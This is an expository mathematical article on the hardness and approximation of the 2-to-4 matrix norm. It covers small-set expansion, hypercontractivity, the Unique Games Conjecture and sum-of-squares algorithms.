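Polynomial-time constant-factor approximation of the 2-to-4 norm is ruled out unless 3-SAT can be solved in about 2^√n steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. An algorithm for 3-SAT with running time 2^(n^0.75) would be a far greater advance than those of October 2026, but it would still be too slow to invalidate this result. If SH fails, Brunner and colleagues suggest assuming only that the power index is positive. That would preserve many other hardness results, but the result for the 2-to-4 norm requires an index above 1/2.

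The new algorithms are very far from running in time 2^√n. They reduce the exponent from n by a factor of about √(log n)/log log n, but reaching √n would require a factor of √n. If the hidden constant were 1, then for n = 2²⁵⁶ the new exponent would be n/2, or 2²⁵⁵, while √n is 2¹²⁸.

Majdoddin also proves a limit on Anthropic's approach. For algorithms that use two balanced ways of merging nodes, under some further restrictions, the method can't reach a running time of 2^(n^(1−η)) for any constant η > 0. OpenAI's algorithm is outside the class that Majdoddin studies, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a running time in general.

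The difficulty of factoring large numbers is not evidence against a satisfiability algorithm that takes 2^√v steps on v variables. Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage*, note that factoring an n-bit number can be written as a satisfiability problem with O(n log n) variables. Such an algorithm would therefore factor the number in about 2^(√(n log n)) steps. The best known classical method, the general number field sieve, is already faster, with an exponent of about n^(1/3)(log n)^(2/3).

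The main evidence for SH is that nobody has found an algorithm that saves a fixed power. Until October 2026, the evidence for ETH was similar. Some narrower hypotheses have also failed. Other researchers had used an assumption about expander graphs to prove lower bounds for clustering. Karthik and Minzer showed that this assumption is false in the range those proofs need, because a polynomial-time algorithm solves the underlying problem there. They recovered the main lower bound from Almost-ETH. Hardness of constant-factor approximation for the 2-to-4 norm requires a weaker assumption than Almost-ETH, since any power index above 1/2 is enough.

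## Small-set expansion and the norm of a graph's top eigenspace

Barak and colleagues also showed how to build a projector from any regular graph so that its 2-to-4 norm is large if most edges from some small set of vertices stay inside the set, and bounded if almost all edges from every small set leave it. According to a conjecture from 2010, telling these two kinds of graph apart is NP-hard. If that is true, approximating the 2-to-4 norm within any constant factor is also NP-hard. The reduction from 3-SAT can't show this because its matrices are too large.

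### Expansion and eigenvalues

In a graph with n vertices, each with D neighbours, the measure μ(S) of a set S of vertices is the fraction of all vertices that S contains. Its expansion Φ(S) is the probability that a random neighbour of a random vertex in S lies outside S. The expansion is 0 when no edge leaves S, and close to 1 when almost every edge with an endpoint in S leaves it.

The normalized adjacency matrix G has the entry 1/D for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Applying G to a function f on the vertices replaces the value at each vertex with the average of f over its neighbours. The eigenvalues of G lie between −1 and 1, and constant functions have eigenvalue 1. For a threshold λ > 0, let V_λ be the space spanned by the eigenvectors with eigenvalue at least λ, and let P_λ be the projector onto V_λ.

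This section uses expectation norms, so ‖f‖₂² is the average of f(x)² over all vertices and ⟨f,g⟩ is the average of f(x)g(x). Let 1_S be the function that equals 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Then ⟨1_S, G1_S⟩ is the probability that a random vertex and a random neighbour of it both lie in S, which gives

⟨1_S, G1_S⟩ = μ(S)(1 − Φ(S)).

If S has low expansion, the left side is nearly as large as ‖1_S‖₂² = μ(S), so a substantial part of 1_S must lie in V_λ. If S is also small, 1_S is spiky, since ‖1_S‖₄/‖1_S‖₂ = μ(S)^(−1/4). A small set with low expansion therefore gives a spiky function close to V_λ. The 2-to-4 norm of P_λ measures how spiky the functions in V_λ can be.

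The eigenvalues alone don't show whether a graph has a small set with low expansion. Cheeger's inequality places the lowest expansion among sets of up to half the vertices between (1−λ₂)/2 and √(2(1−λ₂)), where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue. But λ₂ may be near 1 because of a large set, such as half of the graph, even though every small set expands well.

An extreme example is a graph whose vertices form 100 groups of equal size, with each vertex joined to exactly the vertices in its own group, including itself. The eigenvalue 1 occurs 100 times, and all other eigenvalues are 0. Each group has measure 0.01 and expansion 0. The space V_λ consists of the functions that are constant on each group, and the spikiest of these are nonzero on only one group. The norm of P_λ is therefore 100^(1/4), about 3.16.

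### The Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis

Raghavendra and Steurer proposed the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis (SSEH) in 2010. It states that for every η > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of regular graph:

- some set of measure δ has expansion at most η;
- every set of measure δ has expansion at least 1 − η.

With η = 0.01, the first kind of graph has a set for which 99 percent of the edges from its vertices stay inside the set, while in the second kind, 99 percent of the edges from any set of that size leave it.

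The second kind can exist only if δ isn't much larger than η, because a random set of measure δ keeps about a fraction δ of its edges inside. The hypothesis allows δ to be far smaller than η, so an algorithm that contradicts it, assuming P ≠ NP, has to work for some fixed η at every δ, however small.

### A norm bound forces small sets to expand

Barak and colleagues' theorem about graphs has two directions. The easier one, which other researchers had already used, starts from a bound on the norm. Suppose that P_λ has 2-to-4 norm C, so that ‖g‖₄ ≤ C‖g‖₂ for every g in V_λ. Then every set S of measure δ satisfies

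Φ(S) ≥ 1 − λ − C²√δ.

To prove this, write 1_S = g + r, where g = P_λ1_S and r is a combination of eigenvectors with eigenvalues below λ. The matrix G keeps the two parts perpendicular, so

⟨1_S, G1_S⟩ = ⟨g,Gg⟩ + ⟨r,Gr⟩ ≤ ‖g‖₂² + λ‖r‖₂² ≤ ‖g‖₂² + λδ.

It remains to show that g is short. Because g is the projection of 1_S, its squared length equals ⟨1_S,g⟩. Hölder's inequality with exponents 4/3 and 4 gives

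‖g‖₂² = ⟨1_S,g⟩ ≤ ‖1_S‖_{4/3} · ‖g‖₄ ≤ δ^(3/4) · C‖g‖₂.

Dividing by ‖g‖₂ and squaring gives ‖g‖₂² ≤ C²δ^(3/2), so ⟨1_S, G1_S⟩ is at most λδ + C²δ^(3/2). This inner product also equals δ(1 − Φ(S)), so dividing by δ proves the claim.

For example, if λ = 0.1, C² = 3 and δ = 0.01, the expansion is at least 1 − 0.1 − 3 · 0.1 = 0.6. In a graph with a million vertices, at least 60 percent of the edges from every set of 10,000 vertices would leave the set, and the bound is higher for smaller sets.

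Barak's *SOS Lecture 6* states a slightly sharper bound, (1−λ)(1−C²√δ), which follows from replacing ‖r‖₂² ≤ δ with ‖r‖₂² = δ − ‖g‖₂². With the same numbers it gives 0.63. For the graph with 100 groups, C² is 10 and √δ is 0.1, so the sharper bound is 0, which is the true expansion of a group. In general, the bound is positive for sets of measure δ only if C is below δ^(−1/4), which is the spikiness of 1_S.

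### The Boolean cube

The Boolean cube is the standard example of a graph with a very large top eigenspace that contains no very spiky function. Its vertices are the 2ⁿ sequences x = (x₁, …, xₙ) with entries ±1. Every function on the cube is a polynomial in which no variable has an exponent above 1, because xᵢ² = 1. If its degree is at most d, then

‖f‖₄⁴ ≤ 9^d‖f‖₂⁴.

This is a hypercontractive inequality, a bound on a higher norm by a lower one. The factor 9^d doesn't depend on n.

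The proof is by induction on the number of variables. A function of no variables is a constant, for which ‖f‖₄⁴ = ‖f‖₂⁴. Otherwise, separate the terms that contain xₙ from those that don't and write f = g + xₙh. The functions g and h depend only on the other variables, g has degree at most d, and h has degree at most d−1. Expand f⁴ and average over xₙ = ±1. The terms with odd powers of xₙ cancel, which leaves

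E f⁴ = E g⁴ + 6E g²h² + E h⁴,

where E denotes the average over the cube. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the inductive assumption,

E g²h² ≤ √(E g⁴ · E h⁴) ≤ √(9^d · 9^(d−1)) · E g² · E h² = (9^d/3) · E g² · E h².

Substituting this and the inductive bounds on E g⁴ and E h⁴ gives

E f⁴ ≤ 9^d[(E g²)² + 2E g² · E h² + (E h²)²] = 9^d(E g² + E h²)².

Since E f² = E g² + E h², the right side is 9^d(E f²)², which completes the induction. The lower degree of h supplies the factor 1/3 that turns the coefficient 6 into the 2 needed for a perfect square. (If d = 0, then f is constant and h is zero.)

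The constant isn't the best possible. For the linear function (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n, the average fourth power is 3 − 2/n, while the inequality's upper bound is 9. But the bound must grow with d. The function that equals 1 when x₁ = … = x_d = 1 and 0 otherwise has degree d and is nonzero on a 2^(−d) fraction of inputs, so its ratio ‖f‖₄⁴/‖f‖₂⁴ is 2^d.

This inequality limits how small a set can be if its indicator function is a low-degree polynomial. If 1_S has degree at most d and S has measure δ > 0, then δ ≤ 9^d δ², so S contains at least a fraction 9^(−d) of the cube. For instance, a quadratic polynomial can't be 1 on one percent of the cube and 0 elsewhere, because 1/81 is more than one percent.

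Expansion also depends on the edges. Suppose that a random step flips each coordinate independently with probability 1/4. This defines a weighted graph, the noisy cube, to which the proof above applies unchanged. The expected value of each coordinate after a step is half its value before the step, so a product of k different coordinates is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2^(−k). The eigenvalues of at least 0.1 are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so V_0.1 is the space of polynomials of degree at most 3.

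With n = 100, this space has 166,751 dimensions, compared with 100 in the example with separate groups, but the inequality still gives C⁴ ≤ 9³ and C² ≤ 27. Every set containing one in 10,000 vertices therefore has expansion at least 1 − 0.1 − 27/100 = 0.63. The noisy cube is a small-set expander, although large sets can expand poorly. For example, the half of the cube where x₁ = 1 has expansion only 1/4, because a step leaves it only by flipping x₁. For any fixed λ, the degree stays bounded, so the lower bound on expansion approaches 1 − λ as the sets shrink.

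If each step flips exactly one random coordinate, the conclusion fails. With n = 100, the vertices whose first 10 coordinates all equal 1 make up less than a thousandth of the cube, but only one step in ten leaves this set. A product of k coordinates has eigenvalue 1 − 2k/100, so V_0.1 contains polynomials of degree up to 45, and the factor 9^45 is too large to be useful.

The bound on the norm of degree-d functions is also one that sum-of-squares relaxations can certify.

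### From a spiky function to a set that doesn't expand

The harder direction, which Barak and colleagues proved first, starts from expansion. For the 2-to-4 norm, it says that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every δ > 0,

if every set of measure at most δ has expansion above 1 − cλ⁸, then ‖P_λ‖₂→₄ ≤ 2/√δ.

Equivalently, if V_λ contains a function whose 4-norm is more than 2/√δ times its 2-norm, then there is a set of measure at most δ with at least a cλ⁸ fraction of its edges inside it. For λ = 1/2, this lower bound is c/256. The theorem holds for the 2-to-q norm for every even q ≥ 4, with λ^(2q) in place of λ⁸ and a constant that decreases exponentially in q.

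On the noisy cube, we can find the set with a version of the argument from the proof of Cheeger's inequality, by taking the vertices where a spiky function is large. If f has degree d, then f² has degree at most 2d, so it also lies in a space spanned by eigenvectors with fairly large eigenvalues. When the average of f⁴ is much larger than the square of the average of f², most of the squared length of f² comes from a small set of vertices. Taking the vertices where f² exceeds a random threshold then produces a small set with low expansion.

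On other graphs, f² may be unrelated to the top eigenvectors. Barak gives an example that shows why it isn't enough for a function to be close to V_λ. If a function on 10¹⁰ vertices has mean square 1, adding 1,000 to its value at a single vertex raises the mean square by only about 0.0001 but raises the average fourth power by about 100. The spike comes from the alteration and contains no information about the graph, so a proof has to use the fact that f lies exactly in V_λ.

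Barak and colleagues therefore choose f to maximize ‖f‖₄ among functions in V_λ with ‖f‖₂ = 1, and suppose that ‖f‖₄ > 2/√δ. Let U be the set of vertices where |f| ≥ 1/√δ. Since the mean of f² is 1, U has measure at most δ. The vertices outside U contribute at most 1/δ² to the average of f⁴, which is less than one sixteenth of the total because that average exceeds 16/δ².

Next, divide the coefficient of each eigenvector in f by its eigenvalue. The resulting function g satisfies Gg = f, so the value of f at each vertex is the average of g over the neighbours. The eigenvalues involved are at least λ, which gives ‖g‖₂ ≤ 1/λ. Because g is also in V_λ, it can't be spikier than f, and therefore

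‖g‖₄⁴ ≤ ‖f‖₄⁴/λ⁴.

Now suppose that the neighbours of U are spread over many more vertices than U contains. In the simplest case, |f| equals β throughout U. The average of |g| over the neighbours of each vertex in U is then at least β. If a random step from U is spread evenly over K|U| vertices, or more unevenly over a larger number, then g has mean square at least β²/4 on some set of K|U| vertices. This set contributes at least K · μ(U) · β⁴/16 to the average of g⁴, which is K/16 times the contribution of U to the average of f⁴. Since U contributes at least 15/16 of ‖f‖₄⁴, the two bounds contradict each other once K exceeds about 17/λ⁴, which is about 273 for λ = 1/2.

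So the steps from U must land on a comparatively small set of vertices. Two independent random steps from U therefore arrive at the same vertex with probability at least 1/(K|U|), where K is a constant times 1/λ⁴. If every set of measure at most δ has expansion at least 1 − η, a local version of Cheeger's inequality shows that this probability is at most a constant times √η/|U|. Hence √η must be at least a constant times λ⁴, which gives the λ⁸ in the theorem.

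In general |f| varies over U. The proof groups the vertices into bands within which |f| varies by at most a factor of 100, and applies the argument to each band. The sets of neighbours for different bands can overlap, which would count the same large values of g more than once. To correct for this, the proof works down from the highest band, discards bands that contribute too little compared with a higher one, and subtracts the remaining overlaps, which loses a constant factor. Barak poses finding a simpler proof as an open exercise.

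The two directions don't match exactly. If all sets of measure at most 0.01 expand well enough, the theorem bounds the norm by 20. Applying the easier direction with C² = 400 gives information only about sets of measure below about 6 · 10⁻⁶. This loss is acceptable for a reduction because SSEH allows the relevant sets to be as small as necessary.

### What SSEH rules out

The reduction computes the projector P_½ of a graph and asks for its 2-to-4 norm. To make up for the mismatch between the two directions, it needs graphs of the second kind in which sets much larger than δ also expand. Raghavendra, Steurer and Tulsiani proved that SSEH implies hardness for such graphs. By their result, as Barak uses it, SSEH fails if a polynomial-time algorithm can tell apart the following cases for all sufficiently small δ, where a is a fixed positive constant:

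- some set of measure at most δ has expansion below 0.1;
- for every δ′ ≥ δ, all sets of measure at most δ′ have expansion above 1 − (δ′)^a.

In the first case, the easier direction with λ = 1/2 gives C²√δ > 0.4, so the norm is more than 0.63/δ^(1/4). In the second case, Barak applies the harder direction to sets of measure at most δ^0.2 and gets a norm of at most 2/δ^0.1. If δ = 10⁻¹⁰ is small enough for the unspecified constants, the norm is above 200 in the first case and at most 20 in the second. The ratio grows like δ^(−0.15) as δ shrinks, so an algorithm that approximates the norm within any constant factor would refute SSEH.

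The statement becomes cleaner if we replace δ^0.2 with a fixed measure δ₀ small enough for the harder direction to apply. The norm is then at most c₀ = 2/√δ₀ in the second case, for every δ, and in the first case it exceeds any given C once δ is small enough. So under SSEH, there is a constant c₀ such that for every C > c₀ it is NP-hard to distinguish projectors with norm at most c₀ from projectors with norm at least C.

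All the nonzero singular values of a projector are 1, so this is the gap in the (c, C) guarantee, and SSEH rules out a good polynomial-time approximation of the 2-to-4 norm unless P = NP. The constant c₀ may be large, but adding Gaussian rows, as in the reduction from 3-SAT to projectors, lowers the threshold to just above 3^(1/4), about 1.32, if the reduction can be randomized. A constant-factor approximation would also decide the gap, so SSEH rules that out too.

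### How this differs from the 3-SAT result

The reduction from 3-SAT excludes the same approximation factors in polynomial time, but instead of SSEH it assumes only that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(√n · poly log n). The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) implies this assumption. SSEH is the claim that a particular graph problem, small-set expansion, is NP-hard. Algorithms for 3-SAT, including those of October 2026, have no direct bearing on whether SSEH is true. Conversely, a fast algorithm for small-set expansion could refute SSEH without giving a faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

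If SSEH is true, however, its consequences are stronger. The matrices have polynomial size, so the gap problem is NP-hard, and tensor powers can widen the gap as they do for the p-to-4 norms with p above 2. The table adds SH to both sides to make the running times comparable. Its SSEH entries follow from the reduction and the properties of tensor powers.

| | From SSEH | From 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
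| Assumption behind constant factors | SSEH and P ≠ NP | No 3-SAT algorithm in time 2^(√n · poly log n) |
| Matrix size | Polynomial in the formula | 2^(√n · poly log n) |
| Constant-factor gap problem | NP-hard | As hard as 3-SAT on about log² m variables |
| Times excluded for constant factors, adding SH | Every quasipolynomial time | m^(log^δ m) with δ < 1 |
| Factors excluded in polynomial time, adding SH | exp(log^ε m) with ε < 1 | exp(log^ε m) with ε < 1/2 |
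| Subspaces covered | Top eigenspaces of graphs | Subspaces with no known graph structure |

As the last row shows, an algorithm could compute the norm accurately for the eigenspaces of graphs and still fail on the matrices that encode formulas. NP-hardness under SSEH is also compatible with Barak and colleagues' algorithm, which finds a good approximation in time exp(√n), because a reduction from 3-SAT may produce an instance whose size is a large power of the formula's size.

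### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

SSEH implies the Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002. In a Unique Games instance, each vertex of a graph receives one of R labels, and each edge has a rule that pairs every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. If some labelling satisfies all the rules, finding one is easy, because the label of one vertex determines the labels of all the vertices connected to it. The conjecture says that for every ε > 0 there is an R for which it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some labelling satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from instances where none satisfies more than a fraction ε.

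An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture. *The Unique Games Theorem*, dated September 23, 2026 in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, gives a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT. OpenAI released it on October 6 with a proof in Lean.

The proof is itself partly about small-set expansion. Khot, Minzer and Safra had earlier described the small sets that fail to expand in Grassmann graphs, whose vertices are linear subspaces of a fixed dimension. Xie (2026) explains in *What the Machine Invented* that the new proof encodes labels in a much larger hidden space and adds noise that rarely changes the label an honest decoder recovers, but that every sufficiently rich family of linear functions detects. This lets the earlier theorem on Grassmann graphs apply unchanged. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz describes the encoding as a recursive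 construction unlike the codes researchers had used before.

Theorems that assumed the Unique Games Conjecture now need only standard assumptions. For example, *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) proves a limit on approximating Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The proof starts from Unique Games, so the limit now holds unless randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The hardness of the 2-to-4 norm doesn't follow in the same way, because its reduction starts from small-set expansion and nobody knows how to reduce Unique Games to that problem.

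A natural attempt, which shows where the difficulty lies, takes an instance with R labels and builds a new graph with one vertex for each pair of an old vertex and a label. It connects two pairs if the rule on the edge between their old vertices allows their labels together. A labelling selects one pair for each old vertex, and these pairs form a set of measure 1/R. A step from this set stays inside exactly when the labelling satisfies the rule on the corresponding old edge. With 100 labels, a labelling that satisfies 99 percent of the rules gives a set of measure 0.01 and expansion 0.01.

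The new graph can also contain small sets with low expansion that don't come from a labelling. For example, the set containing all 100 labels for each of one percent of the old vertices has the same expansion as those vertices have in the old graph, regardless of the rules. If that expansion is low, the new graph has a small set that doesn't expand even when every labelling fails.

The attempt might work if small sets in the old graph already expanded. Raghavendra, Steurer and Tulsiani proved that SSEH is equivalent to the Unique Games Conjecture restricted to instances satisfying a mild condition of this kind. The October 2026 theorem includes no guarantee about the expansion of its instances, so it doesn't imply SSEH.

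It does make SSEH more plausible. In 2012 Barak and colleagues considered SSEH and the Unique Games Conjecture likely to be equivalent, because every known algorithm and every known failure of an algorithm applied equally to both. They also regarded the success of sum-of-squares relaxations on all the proposed hard instances of Unique Games as evidence against the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof showed that, if P ≠ NP, these relaxations do not succeed on all instances, so similar successes on small-set expansion are weak evidence against SSEH. Barak also thought that a sufficiently good approximation algorithm for the 2-to-4 norm could probably be extended to Unique Games. If so, such an algorithm running in polynomial time would imply P = NP without assuming SSEH, but nobody has proved that the extension exists.

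### Results since October 2026

None of the theoretical computer science groups in the *OpenAI Math Collection* has small-set expansion in its title. The closest is "Uniform sparsest cut: hardness and semidefinite gaps". *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) defines the uniform sparsest-cut value of a graph as the smallest value of

|∂A| / (|A|(n − |A|))

over all sets A that are neither empty nor the whole vertex set, where |∂A| is the number of edges leaving A. Computing this value exactly is NP-hard.

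Hardness of uniform sparsest cut doesn't by itself establish SSEH, because SSEH concerns only the expansion of small sets. In a graph where each vertex has D neighbours, |∂A| = D|A|Φ(A), so the sparsest-cut ratio of A is DΦ(A)/(n − |A|). For sets of up to half the vertices, this is between DΦ(A)/n and 2DΦ(A)/n. Up to a factor of two, the value of the sparsest cut is therefore D/n times the lowest expansion among these sets. A single large set with low expansion makes the value small even if every small set expands, as happens in the noisy cube when the probability of flipping a coordinate is low.

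Researchers were still assuming SSEH in November 2026. *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which edges an adversary with a limited budget should delete to make the cheapest connected network as expensive as possible. Its algorithms come within a factor of 2 + ε of the best deletion. The paper also shows that, if SSEH holds and P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant factor below 2.

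Hershkowitz and Huang (2026), in *Flows in High Degree Places*, consider routing all the edges of a graph through a spanning tree to minimize congestion, the maximum traffic on any tree edge. Assuming SSEH, they prove that approximating the minimum congestion within any constant factor is NP-hard. Independent work from the same period rules out factors below 2 assuming only P ≠ NP. Here too, proving SSEH would remove the condition from the stronger result.

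Bhattiprolu's November theorem on the ratio √n‖x‖₂/‖x‖₁ shows NP-hardness without assuming SSEH. For the 2-to-4 norm, every known proof that constant-factor approximation is NP-hard still assumes SSEH.

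## Algorithms: which bounds can be computed

Polynomial-time algorithms can bound the 2-to-4 norm of any matrix, but the best known approximation factors grow as a power of the matrix's dimensions. The hardness results exclude only factors that grow more slowly, such as exp(log^ε m). Even under SSEH, there could still be a polynomial-time algorithm with a factor of d^0.001 for matrices with d columns. Known algorithms achieve better factors for some special kinds of matrix, and for all matrices if allowed exponential or nearly exponential time.

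### The eigenvalue bound

Let A have m rows a₁, …, aₘ and d columns, and let T be the largest value of ‖Ax‖₄⁴ on the unit sphere, so that the norm is T^(1/4). The simplest bound uses the d² × d² matrix

M = Σᵢ (aᵢ⊗aᵢ)(aᵢ⊗aᵢ)ᵀ.

The top eigenvalue of M is at least T, because (x⊗x)ᵀM(x⊗x) = ‖Ax‖₄⁴. Hopkins and Tiegel give a short argument that it is at most dT.

Take a top eigenvector of length one and arrange its d² entries as a d × d matrix S. The value of the eigenvalue is then Σᵢ (aᵢᵀSaᵢ)². Only the symmetric part of S affects this sum, so we can assume that S is symmetric and write S = Σᵣ λᵣvᵣvᵣᵀ, where the vᵣ are perpendicular unit vectors and the squares of the λᵣ add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

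Σᵢ (Σᵣ λᵣ⟨aᵢ,vᵣ⟩²)² ≤ Σᵢ Σᵣ ⟨aᵢ,vᵣ⟩⁴ = Σᵣ ‖Avᵣ‖₄⁴ ≤ dT.

The eigenvalue bound therefore approximates the quartic value within a factor of d and the norm within a factor of d^(1/4). The loss arises because the eigenvector can combine d perpendicular inputs, each contributing up to T, while the quartic problem allows only one.

Random matrices show that the loss can be this large. Suppose A has d columns and many more than d² rows, and its entries are independent standard normal variables. Then the average of ⟨aᵢ,x⟩⁴ over the rows is close to 3 for every unit vector x at once. But choosing S = I/√d gives the average of ‖aᵢ‖₂⁴/d, which is about d + 2, so the eigenvalue bound is at least that large. With 10,000 columns, the bound is more than 3,000 times too large.

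### Fixing two of the four arguments

Hopkins and Tiegel improve the factor to √d for the quartic value, or d^(1/8) for the norm. They start from the tensor Σᵢ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ and put a unit vector v into two of its four arguments, which leaves the d × d matrix

M_v = Σᵢ ⟨aᵢ,v⟩² aᵢaᵢᵀ.

For any unit vectors u and v, uᵀM_vu = Σᵢ⟨aᵢ,v⟩²⟨aᵢ,u⟩² is at most T by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it equals T when u and v are both the same unit vector maximizing Σᵢ⟨aᵢ,x⟩⁴. Therefore, T is the maximum, over all unit vectors v, of the largest eigenvalue of M_v.

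Since there are infinitely many v, the algorithm can't compute all these eigenvalues. Hopkins and Tiegel replace the top eigenvalue with the Frobenius norm ‖M_v‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This is at least the top eigenvalue and at most √d times as large. It also has a convenient expansion:

‖M_v‖_F² = Σᵢ ⟨aᵢ,v⟩² · vᵀMᵢv, where Mᵢ = Σⱼ ⟨aᵢ,aⱼ⟩² aⱼaⱼᵀ.

The m matrices Mᵢ don't depend on v. Let μᵢ be the top eigenvalue of Mᵢ, which is at least vᵀMᵢv. Substituting μᵢ leaves a quadratic form in v, with matrix

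M̃ = Σᵢ μᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ.

If λ is the top eigenvalue of M̃, then T² ≤ λ, so √λ is an upper bound on the quartic value. Finding this bound takes m + 1 eigenvalue computations on d × d matrices.

It remains to check that these substitutions lose no more than √d altogether. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives μᵢ ≤ T‖aᵢ‖₂². Expanding ‖aᵢ‖₂⁴ in coordinates and applying the inequality again gives Σᵢ‖aᵢ‖₂⁴ ≤ d²T. If u is the top eigenvector of M̃, then

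λ = Σᵢ μᵢ⟨aᵢ,u⟩² ≤ T Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖₂²⟨aᵢ,u⟩² ≤ T · √(d²T) · √T = dT².

Hence T ≤ √λ ≤ √d · T.

For the four-row matrix in the plane, every μᵢ is 1.5 and M̃ is three times the identity. The true value is 1.5, the new bound is √3 (about 1.73), and the eigenvalue bound is 2.

The method also finds an input whose quartic value is at least T/√d. At least one such input is among the coordinate vectors, the rows of A scaled to length one, and the top eigenvectors of M̃ and the Mᵢ. The computation takes O(m²d² + md³) steps. For the 2-to-q norm with q even, the eigenvalue method gives a factor of d^(1/4), while Hopkins and Tiegel get d^(1/4−1/(2q)), for example d^(1/6) when q = 6.

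An earlier algorithm by Guth, Maldague and Urschel also tests a short list of inputs, consisting of the scaled rows and the top singular direction. Its factor for the 2-to-4 norm is m^(1/12), where m is the number of rows, so which method has the better guarantee depends on the shape of the matrix. The table compares factors for the quartic value.

| Bound | Factor for the quartic value | 10,000 × 10,000 matrix | 10⁸ rows, 10,000 columns |
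|---|---|---|---|
| Hölder bound σ²R² | √m | 100 | 10,000 |
| Top eigenvalue of M | d | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Guth, Maldague and Urschel | m^(1/3) | about 22 | about 464 |
| Hopkins and Tiegel | √d | 100 | 100 |

Hopkins and Tiegel's guarantee is the best of these when m exceeds d^(3/2). They focus on matrices with at least d² rows, the usual case in statistics, where each row is a data point.

For even taller matrices, a known sampling method reduces the number of rows to about d² log d while preserving ‖Ax‖₄ for every x up to a constant factor. With this step, Guth, Maldague and Urschel's algorithm approximates the norm of every matrix within a factor of about d^(1/6). Without it, the algorithm's list of directions can miss those where ‖Ax‖₄ is large. For example, Hopkins and Tiegel construct a matrix with about d³ rows in which a fraction 1/d of the rows have an entry of ±√d in the same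 coordinate. The average fourth power is d along that coordinate but at most a constant along every direction in the list.

Hopkins and Tiegel's approach also cannot improve on the factor √d. With many Gaussian rows, M_v divided by m is close to I + 2vvᵀ. This matrix has one eigenvalue of 3 and d − 1 eigenvalues of 1, so its Frobenius norm is about √d, while its top eigenvalue is 3. A natural improvement would add the p-th powers of the eigenvalues, for some p > 2, and take the p-th root. This loses only a factor of d^(1/p), which is constant when p is about log d. But an algorithm would need to bound the new quantity for all v at once, and the argument for p = 2 does not seem to extend.

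### Sum-of-squares certificates

One way to prove that a quartic form p never exceeds a number v on the unit sphere is to write v‖x‖₂⁴ − p(x) as a sum of squares of quadratic forms. For example,

‖x‖₂⁴ − Σᵢ xᵢ⁴ = Σ xᵢ²xⱼ², summed over all i ≠ j.

The difference (Σxᵢ²)² − Σxᵢ⁴ is the sum of the squares (xᵢxⱼ)² over i ≠ j, so Σxᵢ⁴ is at most 1 on the unit sphere. Standard basis vectors attain this bound, so the identity matrix has 2-to-4 norm 1.

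A computer can find the smallest v with such a proof by semidefinite programming, which optimizes over symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. *Weak Decoupling, Polynomial Folds, and Approximate Optimization over the Sphere* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as an improved eigenvalue bound. Many matrices represent the same quartic form, because (x₁x₁)(x₂x₂) and (x₁x₂)(x₁x₂) are the same product. The eigenvalue bound uses one fixed matrix, while the sum-of-squares bound is the smallest top eigenvalue among all matrices that represent the form. For the four-row matrix, whose form is 1.5‖x‖₂⁴, one of these matrices is 1.5 times the identity, so the sum-of-squares bound is exactly 1.5.

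Higher levels of the sum-of-squares (SoS) relaxation allow longer proofs. At level ℓ, the proof has the form

v − p(x) = Σⱼ Rⱼ(x)² + (‖x‖₂² − 1)Q(x),

where Q and the Rⱼ are arbitrary polynomials and no term on the right has degree above ℓ. On the sphere the last term is zero, so p(x) ≤ v. The semidefinite program has size d^O(ℓ), and its bound can only improve as ℓ grows.

Barak and colleagues work mainly with an equivalent program that they call Tensor-SDP. Its variables are numbers Ẽ[P], one for each polynomial P of degree at most ℓ, which have to behave in some ways like the averages of P(x) over random points x on the sphere. They must satisfy the following conditions:

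- Ẽ is linear and Ẽ[1] = 1.
- Ẽ[P²] ≥ 0 whenever P has degree at most ℓ/2.
- Ẽ[(‖x‖₂² − 1)²] = 0.

Tensor-SDP maximizes Ẽ[‖Ax‖₄⁴], and its basic version has ℓ = 4. Any probability distribution on the sphere satisfies the constraints, so the optimal value is at least T. It may be larger, because some pseudo-expectations don't come from any distribution.

The entangled vector (e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂)/√2, which makes the eigenvalue bound too large for the four-row matrix, doesn't give a pseudo-expectation. It would assign 1/2 to x₁x₁ · x₂x₂ and 0 to x₁x₂ · x₁x₂, but both are the polynomial x₁²x₂², so Ẽ must assign them the same value.

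Hopkins and Tiegel show that SoS relaxations of constant level match their approximation factor on every matrix. For the 2-to-4 norm, their proof amounts to the following identity, in which B = √λ is their bound:

B‖x‖₂⁴ − ‖Ax‖₄⁴ = (1/2B) · ‖Bxxᵀ − Mₓ‖_F² + (1/2B) · (B²‖x‖₂⁴ − ‖Mₓ‖_F²).

The first term on the right is a sum of squares, since the entries of Bxxᵀ − Mₓ are quadratic forms in x. The second is also a sum of squares. The derivation of the bound used only inequalities such as xᵀMᵢx ≤ μᵢ‖x‖₂², whose two sides differ by a sum of squares. All the terms have degree four, so the basic version of Tensor-SDP is already at least as good as √λ.

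### Estimating a mean from corrupted data

The SoS form of the bound matters for statistics. Suppose we want to estimate the mean of a d-dimensional distribution whose fourth moment is bounded in every direction, but an adversary has inspected the sample and replaced a fraction ε of the points. With unlimited computation, we can still estimate the mean with an error of about ε^(3/4), independent of d.

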